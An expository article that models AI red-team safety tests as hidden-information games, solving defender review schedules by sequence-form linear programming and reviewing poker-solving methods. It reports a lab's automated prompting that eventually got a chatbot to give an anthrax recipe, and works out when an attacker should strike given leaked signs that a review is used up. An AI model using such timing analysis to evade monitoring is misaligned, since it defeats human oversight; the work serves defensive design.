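# Solving staged red-team and blue-team safety tests as games: the sequence form, randomised defence and its limits

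## Staged safety tests as games with hidden information

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. It is routine in computer security, and AI developers have adopted it too. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a set of definitions from the US standards institute, a red team emulates an adversary's attacks on an organisation, a blue team defends the organisation's systems, and a neutral white team referees. An AI red team often searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, according to Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It has to get past safeguards, which are components that can block, flag or review a request or an output. The attacker is the side that tries to obtain a harmful result, whether it is a friendly red team or a real adversary,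 and the defender is the side that chooses the checks and safeguards.

A defender can rarely run every check on every request, so it has to choose which ones to run. The attacker also makes choices, and neither side sees everything the other does. Game theory studies such choices, and one of its tools, the sequence form, is a compact way to write down a game with several stages and hidden information so that a computer can work out good random strategies for both sides. The tool is decades old and well proven, but nobody appears to have published a sequence-form solution of a real AI red-team campaign. Its use there is therefore a modelling proposal that combines methods that work elsewhere.

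### What happens in a staged test

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines AI models for serious risks. Four experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company behind the model, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

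In each round, or stage, of such a test, the attacker tries something and learns a little from the response before acting again. From a refusal, the attacker learns that something stopped the request, but not which safeguard did it or how narrowly the attempt failed. Some testers get more feedback. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising the work of US and UK government testers with AI companies, credits real-time classifier signals (readings from the automated filters as they judge a request) with helping testers find subtler holes. It also reports that repeated rounds of British testing on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. How much the attacker learns between stages is therefore part of the test's design, and any model of the test has to specify it.

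The defender's view is partial in a different way, because it sees requests but not intentions. A student and a poisoner may use the same words to ask how a toxin behaves in storage. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its model of chatbot attacks. The user knows whether the objective is benign or malicious, the defender does not, and the two exchange messages for a fixed number of turns. In *RvB* (2026), a framework in which AI agents take turns attacking and repairing a system, the attacker also lacks information. The red team observes the system's current state but not the logic of the blue team's defence.

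Because the attacker can keep trying, testers often report how much time or money a break takes. Davies, the head of the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that some models took 10 minutes to break at first and 7 hours half a year later. In a July 2026 test by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers patch what testers find and attackers look for something new, a cycle that Bengio and colleagues compare to a game of cat and mouse.

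### Why a random check can beat a fixed one

Content filters use computing power, and human reviewers cannot keep up with a chat service that has millions of users. Suppose, then, that a defender can run only one of two safeguards on each request: an input filter, which screens the user's request, or an output check, which screens the model's answer. The attacker has two attacks. In a disguised request, the wording hides the purpose, but the answer is in plain language. In a disguised answer, the attacker asks openly but wants the reply in code. The table gives the attacker's chance of success for each pairing of attack and safeguard, using invented numbers.

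| | Input filter runs | Output check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disguised answer | 0 | 0.6 |

If the defender always runs the input filter, the attacker settles on disguised requests and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender always runs the output check, disguised answers succeed 60% of the time. The attacker can learn which attack works better without inside information, by sending each one a few times and counting the refusals.

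The defender can also choose at random for each request, running the input filter with probability p and the output check otherwise. A disguised request then succeeds with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which is 0.2 + 0.6p. A disguised answer succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − p), which is 0.6 − 0.6p. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, and they meet at p = 1/3, where both equal 0.4. At that value the attacker succeeds 40% of the time whatever it does, compared with 60% against the better fixed defence. Choosing between the two checks with equal probability would be worse, because disguised requests would then succeed half the time.

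By the same calculation, an attacker that chooses each of its two attacks with probability one half succeeds 40% of the time whichever safeguard the defender uses, so the defender cannot push the rate lower. Each side's strategy is now a best response to the other's, meaning that no other strategy would do better against it. Such a pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium.

The number that a player receives at the end of a game is its payoff. Here the attacker's payoff is its chance of success and the defender's is the same number with a minus sign, which makes the game zero-sum: one player's gain is always the other's loss. For finite two-player games of this kind the minimax theorem holds. The lowest ceiling that the defender can put on the attacker's expected payoff equals the highest floor that the attacker can secure for itself, and this common number is the value of the game.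 Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, derives the theorem from linear programming, the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. In the example, the defender solves this programme:

- minimise v
- subject to 0.2 + 0.6p ≤ v, 0.6 − 0.6p ≤ v and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1

The attacker, sending disguised requests with probability q, solves its mirror image:

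- maximise w
- subject to w ≤ 0.8q, w ≤ 0.6 − 0.4q and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1

Here the attacker's success rate is 0.8q against the input filter and 0.6 − 0.4q against the output check. Both programmes have the optimum 0.4. They are duals of each other, and the equality of their optima is the minimax theorem for this game. Von Neumann and Dantzig noticed the connection in the late 1940s.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The value of a game is instead an upper bound on the attacker's success, but only for an attacker restricted to the moves in the model. An attack left out of the table could still do better than 0.4.

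The defender could publish its proportions, a form of commitment, without losing anything here, since both attacks do equally well against them. But it has to hide each individual draw, because an attacker that saw which safeguard was running would choose the attack that works best against it. The defender's best option would then be the output check, with a value of 0.6. Some models assume the attacker has this information. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), for example, treats chatbot attack and defence as a game of perfect information, in which each player sees every earlier move. The defender gains nothing by randomising in a zero-sum game of this type.

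A random check is not enough by itself in a staged test, because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 40% chance on each of five independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, about 92%. The defence has to penalise attempts, for instance by closing the account after a flagged request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* classes measures that keep people off a system as access safeguards. Once a flagged attempt affects the next one, a table of single encounters can't represent the problem.

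### Trees, information sets and strategies

A staged safety test can be represented as a game tree. The tree starts at a root, each branch is a move, and each path ends at a leaf, where the players receive their payoffs. At a chance move, the next branch follows a known probability distribution instead of a player's choice. A tree for a chatbot test might open with a chance move that makes the user honest 99 times in 100 and malicious once. The user learns the result and sends a request, the defender picks a safeguard, the user sees an answer or a refusal, and the next stage begins.

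Game trees represent hidden information with information sets, which Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player to move cannot tell apart. If an honest and a malicious user send the same request, the two resulting points belong to the same information set, and the defender must treat both alike. In the two-safeguard game, the defender draws first, and the attacker then moves at an information set that contains both results of the draw.

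A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies one move for every information set a player might reach. A defender with two options at each of 20 information sets has 2²⁰ pure strategies, more than a million. A player using a mixed strategy picks one of these plans at random at the start of the game. A player using a behaviour strategy instead makes a separate random choice at each information set, which the same defender can specify with just 20 probabilities.

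### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

A player can replace a million weights with 20 probabilities and lose nothing if it has perfect recall, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did. Von Stengel states this condition in terms of the tree, requiring that the player's own earlier moves be the same for every point in any one of its information sets. Kuhn proved that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the opponent does.

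Suppose a defender protects two stages and, when choosing its second move, knows only its first. At the start, it randomly chooses to run the input filter in both stages, with probability 1/3, or the output check in both, with probability 2/3. The matching behaviour strategy gives each move at an information set its share of the total weight on the plans that lead there. In the first stage, the filter therefore gets probability 1/3 and the output check 2/3. In the second, the defender repeats its first move with certainty, which is a poor defence against an attacker that learns from the first stage. Drawing independently in each stage with the same probabilities corresponds to a different mixed strategy, with weight 1/9 on using the filter twice, 4/9 on using the output check twice, and 2/9 on each order of using both.

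If the defender forgets which safeguard it ran first, its two second-stage situations merge into one information set, where it can choose only a single probability r of running the filter. To copy the original plan, it must never switch safeguards. But it switches from the filter to the output check with probability (1/3)(1 − r), which is zero only if r = 1, and from the output check to the filter with probability (2/3)r, which is zero only if r = 0. No behaviour strategy can therefore copy the plan, although the single draw at the start still does.

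*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) extends the result to players who are unaware of some possible events, such as a defender whose staff have not thought of a certain attack. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that a player who is unaware of what happened does not falsely believe that something else happened.

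### Payoffs that are not opposed

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not be opposed. Such a game still has a Nash equilibrium, but it may have several, with different payoffs. Von Stengel gives a small example with three strategies for one player, two for the other, and three equilibria, in which the second player's expected payoffs are 4, 8/3 and 2/3. A general-sum game therefore has no single value for a defender to secure, and the pair of linear programmes that solved the two-safeguard game does not apply.

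For staged games, the linear-programming method therefore assumes that payoffs are zero-sum and that both players have perfect recall. Under these assumptions, the sequence form describes each player's strategy by a realisation plan, which gives the probability that the player plays each sequence of their own moves. The resulting linear programme grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree.

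## A two-round test with one deep review, solved by hand

Suppose a red team gets two rounds with a guarded model, and the defender can do only one deep review, in which an analyst reads everything that happened in a round and catches any attack in it. The red team may attack in one round or in neither. It scores 1 for an attack in an unreviewed round and 0 for never attacking. An attack in the reviewed round scores −1, because the red team loses its account and reveals its method. The defender's score is always the negative of the red team's, so the game is zero-sum.

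The answer also depends on whether the attacker finds out before round two that the defender has used its review. A defender could reveal this by accident if replies normally take a second and a reviewed round takes an hour. The game's value to the attacker is 0 in the blind version, where the attacker learns nothing between the rounds, and 1/3 in the visible version.

This test is an inspection game, a type that mathematicians have already applied to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends one by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods and the other side can count the visits. The visible version is the smallest interesting case of Dresher's game.

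### Sequences and their weights

The defender's only decision in the tree is whether to review round one (R) or save the review for round two (S). The tree leaves out the option of saving the review and then not using it, because that can only help the attacker. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) proves that such pruning is safe, because every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game extends to one of the full game.

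The attacker either attacks in round one (G, for "go") or waits (W), without seeing the defender's choice. If it waits, it can attack in round two (g) or quit (q). In the blind version, the attacker has one information set per round, and each contains two points of the tree, one after R and one after S.

A sequence lists only a player's own moves on the path from the root to some point in the tree. The defender has three sequences: the empty sequence ∅, R and S. The attacker has five: ∅, G, W, Wg and Wq. In general, a player has one sequence for each choice at each of their information sets, plus the empty one.

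The weight of a sequence in a realisation plan is the probability that the player makes all the moves in it, provided that the opponent and chance do their part in leading there. The attacker's weights x have to satisfy three equations:

- x(∅) = 1
- x(G) + x(W) = x(∅)
- x(Wg) + x(Wq) = x(W)

The empty sequence has weight 1 because the player has made no choice yet. At each information set, the weight of the sequence leading there splits among the available moves. The defender's weights y are nonnegative and satisfy y(∅) = 1 and y(R) + y(S) = y(∅).

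von Stengel proves that these conditions are enough. Every mixed strategy yields weights that satisfy them, and all weights that satisfy them come from some mixed strategy. Two mixed strategies with the same realisation plan also lead to every point of the tree with the same probability, whatever the opponent does, so the switch from strategies to weights loses nothing that matters for play.

To write the attacker's equations in a form a computer can use, we put their coefficients in a matrix E, with one row per equation and one column per sequence, and their right-hand sides in a vector e. The conditions are then Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

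| Row of E | ∅ | G | W | Wg | Wq | Entry of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Round one | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round two | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The defender's equations give a smaller matrix F and vector f in the same way.

### The payoff matrix

The payoff matrix A has a row for each attacker sequence and a column for each defender sequence. If a pair of sequences leads to a leaf, the entry is the attacker's payoff there. All other entries are zero and appear as blanks in the table.

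| | ∅ | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | | | |
| G | | −1 | 1 |
| W | | | |
| Wg | | 1 | −1 |
| Wq | | 0 | 0 |

When a game has chance moves, we also multiply each payoff by the probabilities of the chance moves on its path, then add the results for leaves that share a pair of sequences. For example, if one user in a hundred is malicious, a successful attack worth 1 contributes 0.01.

To find the attacker's expected payoff, multiply each entry of A by the weights of its row and its column and add up the results. The usual notation for this sum is xᵀAy. In the blind version it comes to

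x(G)·(y(S) − y(R)) + x(Wg)·(y(R) − y(S)).

With behaviour strategies, the second term would contain the attacker's probability of waiting multiplied by its probability of then attacking, and each extra stage in a longer game would add another factor to such products. Von Stengel's lecture slides, *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, present the sequence form as a change of variables that replaces each product with a single unknown. The payoff is then linear in one player's weights when the other's are fixed.

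### From a best response to a linear programme

Suppose that the defender has settled on a plan y. The attacker's best response is the solution of a linear programme:

- maximise xᵀ(Ay)
- subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0

The defender wants the y that makes this maximum as small as possible. But if y becomes an unknown too, the objective multiplies unknowns by each other and the programme stops being linear. Duality gets round the problem. The dual of the attacker's programme has the same optimum and one unknown for each row of E, here u₀, u₁ and u₂:

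- minimise u₀
- subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay

Now y appears only in the constraints, and no unknown multiplies it. The defender can therefore treat it as a variable, add its own conditions and solve for everything at once:

- minimise u₀
- subject to Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, Fy = f and y ≥ 0

In the blind version, the first set of constraints has one line for each attacker sequence:

- ∅: u₀ ≥ u₁
- G: u₁ ≥ y(S) − y(R)
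- W: u₁ ≥ u₂
- Wg: u₂ ≥ y(R) − y(S)
- Wq: u₂ ≥ 0

At the optimum, u₂ is the most the attacker can expect from waiting for round two, and u₁ is the most it can expect from the whole game. The constraints work backwards through the attacker's options. Together they require u₀ to be at least y(S) − y(R), at least y(R) − y(S) and at least 0. The first two bounds are negatives of each other, so u₀ can be 0 only if y(S) = y(R). The defender therefore reviews each round with probability 1/2, and the value of the game is 0.

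As in the two-safeguard game, the attacker's programme is the dual of the defender's. It maximises the smaller of the attacker's two payoffs, which are x(Wg) − x(G) against R and x(G) − x(Wg) against S. These are negatives of each other, so the maximum is again 0, and any plan with x(G) = x(Wg) achieves it. The attacker therefore has infinitely many optimal plans, including never attacking and tossing a coin to choose which round to attack in, whereas the defender has only one.

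The same construction works for every finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, and the solutions of the final programme and its dual are exactly the equilibria.

### When the attacker sees the review

In the visible version, the tree has the same moves and the same payoffs. The only change is that the attacker's information set in round two splits in two. After waiting, the attacker either sees that the review is spent, and chooses between g and q, or sees that it is unspent, and chooses between g′ and q′. The attacker now has seven sequences, and a second equation for round two joins the first:

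- x(Wg) + x(Wq) = x(W)
- x(Wg′) + x(Wq′) = x(W)

Each of the two information sets receives the full weight x(W), because the defender's move decides which one arises. The weights of all the sequences that end in round two can therefore add up to more than 1, so a realisation plan is not a probability distribution over sequences.

The payoff matrix changes accordingly:

| | ∅ | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
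| ∅ | | | |
| G | | −1 | 1 |
| W | | | |
| Wg | | 1 | |
| Wq | | 0 | |
| Wg′ | | | −1 |
| Wq′ | | | 0 |

The dual gains an unknown, with u₂ now belonging to the "spent" information set and u₃ to the "unspent" one:

- ∅: u₀ ≥ u₁
- G: u₁ ≥ y(S) − y(R)
- W: u₁ ≥ u₂ + u₃
- Wg and Wq: u₂ ≥ y(R) and u₂ ≥ 0
- Wg′ and Wq′: u₃ ≥ −y(S) and u₃ ≥ 0

The smallest possible u₂ is y(R), since an attacker that finds the review used attacks and gains 1. The smallest possible u₃ is 0, since an attacker that finds it unused does best to quit. Waiting is therefore worth y(R) to the attacker, and attacking at once is worth y(S) − y(R) = 1 − 2y(R). The first rises with y(R) and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at y(R) = 1/3. The defender therefore reviews round one with probability 1/3 and saves the review with probability 2/3, and the value of the game is 1/3.

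The attacker attacks at once with probability 1/3. Otherwise it waits, and then attacks only if the review has been used. Its expected payoff is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3 against R and 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 against S, so this plan guarantees an expected 1/3 whatever the defender does.

The defender thus loses 1/3 because of the leaked feedback, even if it adapts as well as possible. It loses more if it does not know of the leak and still reviews each round with probability 1/2. The attacker then waits, finds that the review has already been used half the time, and earns 1/2 on average. This is 1/6 more than the value of the game, an excess that game theorists call the exploitability of the defender's strategy.

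### Turning weights back into moves

A realisation plan is convenient for solving a game but awkward for playing one. Dividing the weight of each sequence by the weight of the sequence one move shorter gives a behaviour strategy. In the visible version, the attacker's optimal plan has x(W) = 2/3 and x(Wg) = 2/3, so an attacker that waits and finds the review already used attacks with probability (2/3)/(2/3) = 1.

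In the blind version, one of the attacker's optimal plans has x(G) = x(Wg) = 1/4, which leaves x(W) = 3/4. The attacker therefore attacks in round one with probability 1/4 and, if it has waited, attacks in round two with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. If the sequence leading to an information set has weight 0, the player's own moves never reach that set, so any choice there will do.

The division works because of perfect recall, and so do the linear constraints. Only one of the player's own sequences then leads to each information set, so the constraint there has a single weight to split. Suppose instead that two of a forgetful player's own sequences, σ and τ, lead to the same information set. It then has to make its next move c with the same probability after both:

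x(σc)/x(σ) = x(τc)/x(τ)

Multiplying out gives x(σc)·x(τ) = x(τc)·x(σ). This constraint equates products of unknowns, so a linear programme cannot include it. It applies when the defender forgets whether it has used its review.

A better notation does not remove the difficulty in general. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee itself a given payoff, so an efficient method for this problem would also solve many others that have no known efficient method. They also showed that such a player's best behaviour strategy may need irrational probabilities, whereas a linear programme with rational data that has an optimum always has a rational one.

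### How much the leak costs with other numbers

The figure of 1/3 depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose a caught attack gives the attacker −b instead of −1, with b at least 0. In the visible version, waiting is still worth y(R), but attacking at once is worth 1 − (1 + b)·y(R). These are equal when y(R) = 1/(2 + b), which is also the value of the game. In the blind version, the defender still reviews each round with probability 1/2, and the value is (1 − b)/2, or 0 if b exceeds 1.

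| Penalty b | Value, blind | Value, visible | Cost of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 3/20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

With no penalty, the leak does no harm, because an attacker that loses nothing by being caught has no use for knowing when to stay away. In a two-round game, the harm is greatest at b = 1, the penalty in the running example. It then falls, because a heavy penalty discourages even an attacker that can watch for the review from gambling in the first round.

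Von Stengel proves a formula for the value of the visible game. With one possible attack (b = 1), n rounds and m reviews, the value is C(n − 1, m) divided by C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m rounds out of n. With a single review, this is (n − 1)/(n + 1). In the blind game with one review, the defender is equally likely to review each round, and the attacker gets 1 − 2/n on average.

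| Rounds, with one review | Value, blind | Value, visible | Cost of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/15 |
| 10 | 4/5 | 9/11 | 1/55 |

Hiding a single review spread over ten rounds hardly matters, because one review protects so little. Hiding reviews matters more when there are many of them. With five reviews in ten rounds, the blind value is 0, because an attack in any round is as likely to fail as to succeed, while the visible value is about 0.20.

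The defender never learns of an attack in a round it did not review, but this does surprisingly little harm in these games. If the attacker has only one attack to make, the defender's later choices do not suffer. After an unnoticed success nothing is left to protect, so the defender can act as if the attack were still to come. Von Stengel proves that the defender's later choices do not suffer when the attacker has several attacks either. With three rounds and one review, for example, the defender should review round one with probability 1/4 whether the attacker plans one attack or two, although the value rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

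This independence holds only if the penalty for a caught attack is a fixed multiple of what that attack would have earned. A flat penalty, such as closing the account, would break this condition if the attacker were collecting the parts of a dangerous procedure and the last part were worth the most. The defender's best choice would then depend on how many parts the attacker already had, which the defender cannot see. The sequence form can still represent that game, using information sets for what the defender does not know, but the short formula no longer applies.

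### How much smaller the sequence form is

The sequence form doesn't make the two-round test any smaller. The blind attacker has five sequences but only three plans worth distinguishing: attack in the first round, attack in the second, or never attack. The sequence form helps in tests with more stages and more feedback.

Suppose that in each stage a player chooses between two actions and then receives one of two signals, such as an answer or a refusal. The player can be in any of four situations at the second stage and any of 16 at the third. Each situation is an information set with two moves. A reduced pure strategy omits moves at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out, but it must still specify a move for every signal that might arrive. If there are N reduced strategies for a given number of stages, adding one more stage at the start gives 2N², because the player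 chooses one of two first actions and then any of the N continuations after each of the two signals.

| Stages | Information sets | Sequences | Reduced pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 43 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 171 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | 683 | 2,147,483,648 |

At five stages, the sequence form needs 683 sequences for this player. A payoff table like that of the two-safeguard game would need more than two billion rows for this player alone, or 2³⁴¹ rows (a 103-digit number) without the reduction.

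Von Stengel calls information sets parallel when the player has made the same moves before reaching them but has learnt different things. A strategy must fix a move at every one of these sets, so the numbers of options multiply. Each sequence belongs to only one line of play, so the numbers of sequences add. A staged safety test consists largely of attempts and responses, so it has many parallel information sets.

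The sequence form still grows in proportion to the game tree. In the example, each further stage roughly quadruples the number of sequences, which reaches 699,051 at ten stages. Some games can be solved without building the tree. Dresher's visible game depends only on how many rounds, reviews and attacks remain, so a recursion over those three numbers solves it. This works because hidden information doesn't matter in that game, and von Stengel leaves open how far such recursions extend to games where it does.

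### Four papers and a long gap

The method first appeared in a three-page Soviet paper, Romanovsky's *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962). It turned a zero-sum game tree with perfect recall into a matrix game whose strategies obey linear constraints. Abraham Charnes had solved games of this type by linear programming in 1953. English-speaking researchers overlooked Romanovsky's paper for decades. Reinhard Selten defined the same strategy spaces in 1988 because he needed their linearity, but he did not use them for computation.

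Koller and Megiddo rediscovered half of the idea. They described one player by the weights of its sequences and the other by its pure strategies. The resulting programme has few unknowns but possibly exponentially many constraints. Their algorithm generates constraints only as needed and runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, described both players by sequences, which removed the exponential list of constraints. He had come to the problem through variations on the inspection game.

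In the same year, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the approach to general-sum games. Both players' best-response conditions form a linear complementarity problem, which is a set of linear constraints plus a requirement that at least one variable in each of certain pairs of nonnegative variables is zero. The size of this problem also grows only in proportion to the tree, but it is harder to solve than a linear programme, and the method finds just one equilibrium. In *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002) let the user choose the starting point, which can lead to different equilibria. Their program solved typical games with several hundred nodes in under a minute, where using a table of reduced strategies would have been impractical.

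The sequence form remains the usual starting point for new work. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to games in which some moves are randomly unavailable, for example because a road is closed to a pursuer or, in a safety test, a reviewer is off duty. Writing every combination of available moves into the tree can make it exponentially larger. The paper shows that if availability is independent across information sets, there are approximate strategies whose description stays polynomial in the size of the original game. It computes them with an iterative solver, a type of method also used when a game tree is too large for a linear programme.

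## Poker and the methods that solve large games

Poker has the features that make a staged safety test hard to solve. Each player holds cards that the opponent cannot see, play runs over several rounds, and every bet reveals a little about the bettor's hand. Poker's rules are fixed and public, so researchers can measure exactly how far a strategy falls short of an equilibrium. Many methods for solving large zero-sum games with hidden information come from attempts to solve poker.

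The first attempts to solve poker games used the linear programme from the two-round test. Koller and Pfeffer solved games with up to 140,000 nodes this way in 1997, according to *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2007). On its own, the approach can handle games with about a million nodes. Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

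### Shrinking the game first

Rhode Island Hold'em is a small poker game that researchers invented as a test problem. Each player gets one private card, and two shared cards follow. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, far too many for the linear programme. Gilpin and Sandholm solved the game in 2005 by first merging situations that differ only in ways that cannot affect play. This merging is called lossless abstraction because an equilibrium of the smaller game translates back into an equilibrium of the original.

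Suits give the simplest example of hands that can be merged. A Texas hold'em player can receive any of 1,326 two-card hands, but only 169 are really different before any shared cards appear. An ace and king of hearts, for example, is then worth exactly as much as an ace and king of spades. *Theoretical and Practical Advances on Smoothing for Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2017) reports that such merging cut Rhode Island Hold'em from 3.1 billion nodes to a size of about 50 million. The smaller game had 3.94 million information sets, and a linear-programme solver found an exact equilibrium.

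Texas hold'em has many more equivalent hands to merge, but it is still enormous after merging. For the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, Gilpin and Sandholm used lossy abstraction, which also groups hands that are similar but not equivalent. They scored each hand by how often it would win, lose or draw, and clustered hands with similar scores. This left 15 classes of hand in the first betting round, 225 in the second and 900 in the third. They replaced the fourth round with estimated payoffs. Solving the linear programme still took six days and 70 gigabytes of memory.

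### Why linear-programme solvers ran out of memory

The payoff matrix A has an entry for every pair of sequences that leads to a leaf. In poker, almost any hand of one player can face almost any hand of the other after the same bets. If each player has 1,000 possible hands, a single line of betting adds about 2,000 sequences but about a million matrix entries. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, report an example from the last betting round of a no-limit hold'em hand, where players may choose their bet sizes. The two players had 129,222 sequences between them, and the matrix had 53.6 million nonzero entries.

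A standard linear-programme solver needs all these entries in memory. Interior-point solvers, which move through the middle of the feasible region, also have to solve a large system of equations at every iteration. Iterative methods avoid both requirements because they only multiply A by the current strategies. A program can work out each entry from the rules when it needs it, by comparing two hands and looking up the size of the pot, and then discard it. Its memory use grows with the number of sequences, while a linear-programme solver's can grow with the square of that number.

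### A saddle point over two treeplexes

The iterative methods start from the same game in a different form. With x for the attacker's realisation plan and y for the defender's, the problem is

min over y, max over x, of xᵀAy, subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0, Fy = f and y ≥ 0.

A solution, called a saddle point, is a Nash equilibrium. First-order methods approach it using only gradients. The attacker's gradient is the vector Ay, which lists what each of its sequences would earn against the defender's current plan, y. The defender's is −Aᵀx. The gap measures progress. It is the most an attacker could earn against y minus the least a defender could concede against x, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

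The set of realisation plans has a shape that these methods exploit. In 2010 Hoda and colleagues named it the treeplex and defined it by three rules:

- The set of probability distributions over a finite number of moves is a treeplex.
- Several treeplexes side by side form a treeplex.
- Attaching a treeplex to a move of another treeplex, and scaling it by the weight of that move, gives a treeplex.

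In the blind version of the two-round test, the attacker's treeplex starts with a distribution over attacking and waiting in round one. Waiting leads to a second distribution, over attacking and quitting, whose weights add up to x(W) instead of 1. In the visible version, waiting leads to two such distributions in parallel, each with weights that add up to x(W).

A modified blind test can also show how the methods work. In the earlier tree, uniform play is already optimal for the defender, so this version adds back the option of saving the review and then not using it, which that tree left out. The value of the game is still 0, but a solver has to learn to avoid that option.

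Both players start by choosing uniformly at every information set. The defender reviews round one with probability 1/2, reviews round two with probability 1/4, and reviews nothing with probability 1/4. Attacking in round one against this defender earns −1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0. Waiting and then attacking earns 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and quitting earns 0. The uniform attacker waits and then attacks a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The best response is to always wait and then attack, which earns 0.5.

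### One update, from the leaves to the root

An ordinary gradient step would push some weights below zero and break the equations that tie them together. First-order methods instead choose a new plan by balancing a high payoff, as measured by the current gradient, against a small distance from the current plan. A function called a regulariser defines the distance. For a single distribution with probabilities p, a common choice is the negative entropy, the sum of p ln p over all moves. The dilated entropy extends this to a treeplex by multiplying the negative entropy at each information set by the weight of the sequence that leads there, then adding up the results. Some versions include an extra constant for each set.

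Because of this scaling, the program can solve the whole problem with small local calculations. Let η be the step size. In the version with all constants equal to 1, the update starts at the attacker's last information sets and works backwards:

1. The value q of each move is its entry in the gradient, plus the values of any information sets that it leads to.
2. The program multiplies the current probability of each move by e raised to the power ηq.
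3. It adds up the results, and divides each by the total to get the new probabilities.
4. It passes (1/η) ln(total) up the tree as the value of the information set.

In the example with η = 1, the calculation starts in round two. Attacking is worth 1/2 and quitting 0, so the products are 0.824 and 0.5, which sum to 1.324. The new probability of attacking in round two is therefore 0.824/1.324, or about 0.62, and the value of reaching that round is ln 1.324, or about 0.281. In round one, attacking is worth 0 and waiting 0.281, so the new probability of waiting is 0.57. A second pass, from the root to the leaves, multiplies these probabilities to get the weights, for example x(Wg) = 0.57 × 0.62, or about 0.35. Both passes take time proportional to the number of sequences.

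### Two methods with fast guarantees

Yurii Nesterov's excessive gap technique, from 2005, smooths the defender's problem. The defender wants to minimise its worst-case loss, but the attacker's best response jumps from one sequence to another as the defender's plan changes, and gradients are unreliable near such a jump. The technique subtracts a small multiple μ of the regulariser from the attacker's payoff, so the attacker's best response mixes several sequences and changes gradually.

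It smooths the defender's best response in the same way, with enough smoothing at the start that the defender's smoothed worst case lies below the attacker's smoothed guarantee. Without smoothing, the worst case can never be below the guarantee. Because smoothing reverses this order, the true gap between them is at most a constant times the amount of smoothing. Each step moves one player towards a smoothed best response, multiplies that player's μ by 1 − 2/(t + 3), where t counts the steps, and keeps the order reversed, so the true gap shrinks with the smoothing. A step for one player needs three multiplications by A or its transpose and three passes through a treeplex.

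In mirror descent, which is simpler, both players repeat the update from the last section, each against the other's current plan. In the optimistic version, each player guesses that the next gradient will equal the last one and takes a provisional step on that guess before playing. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) prove in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions* that this guess speeds up convergence. A player's guess is wrong only to the extent that the opponent's plan has changed. The bound on each player's losses contains a positive term for wrong guesses and a negative term for changes in the player's own plan. If the steps are small enough, each player's negative terms cancel the other's positive terms.

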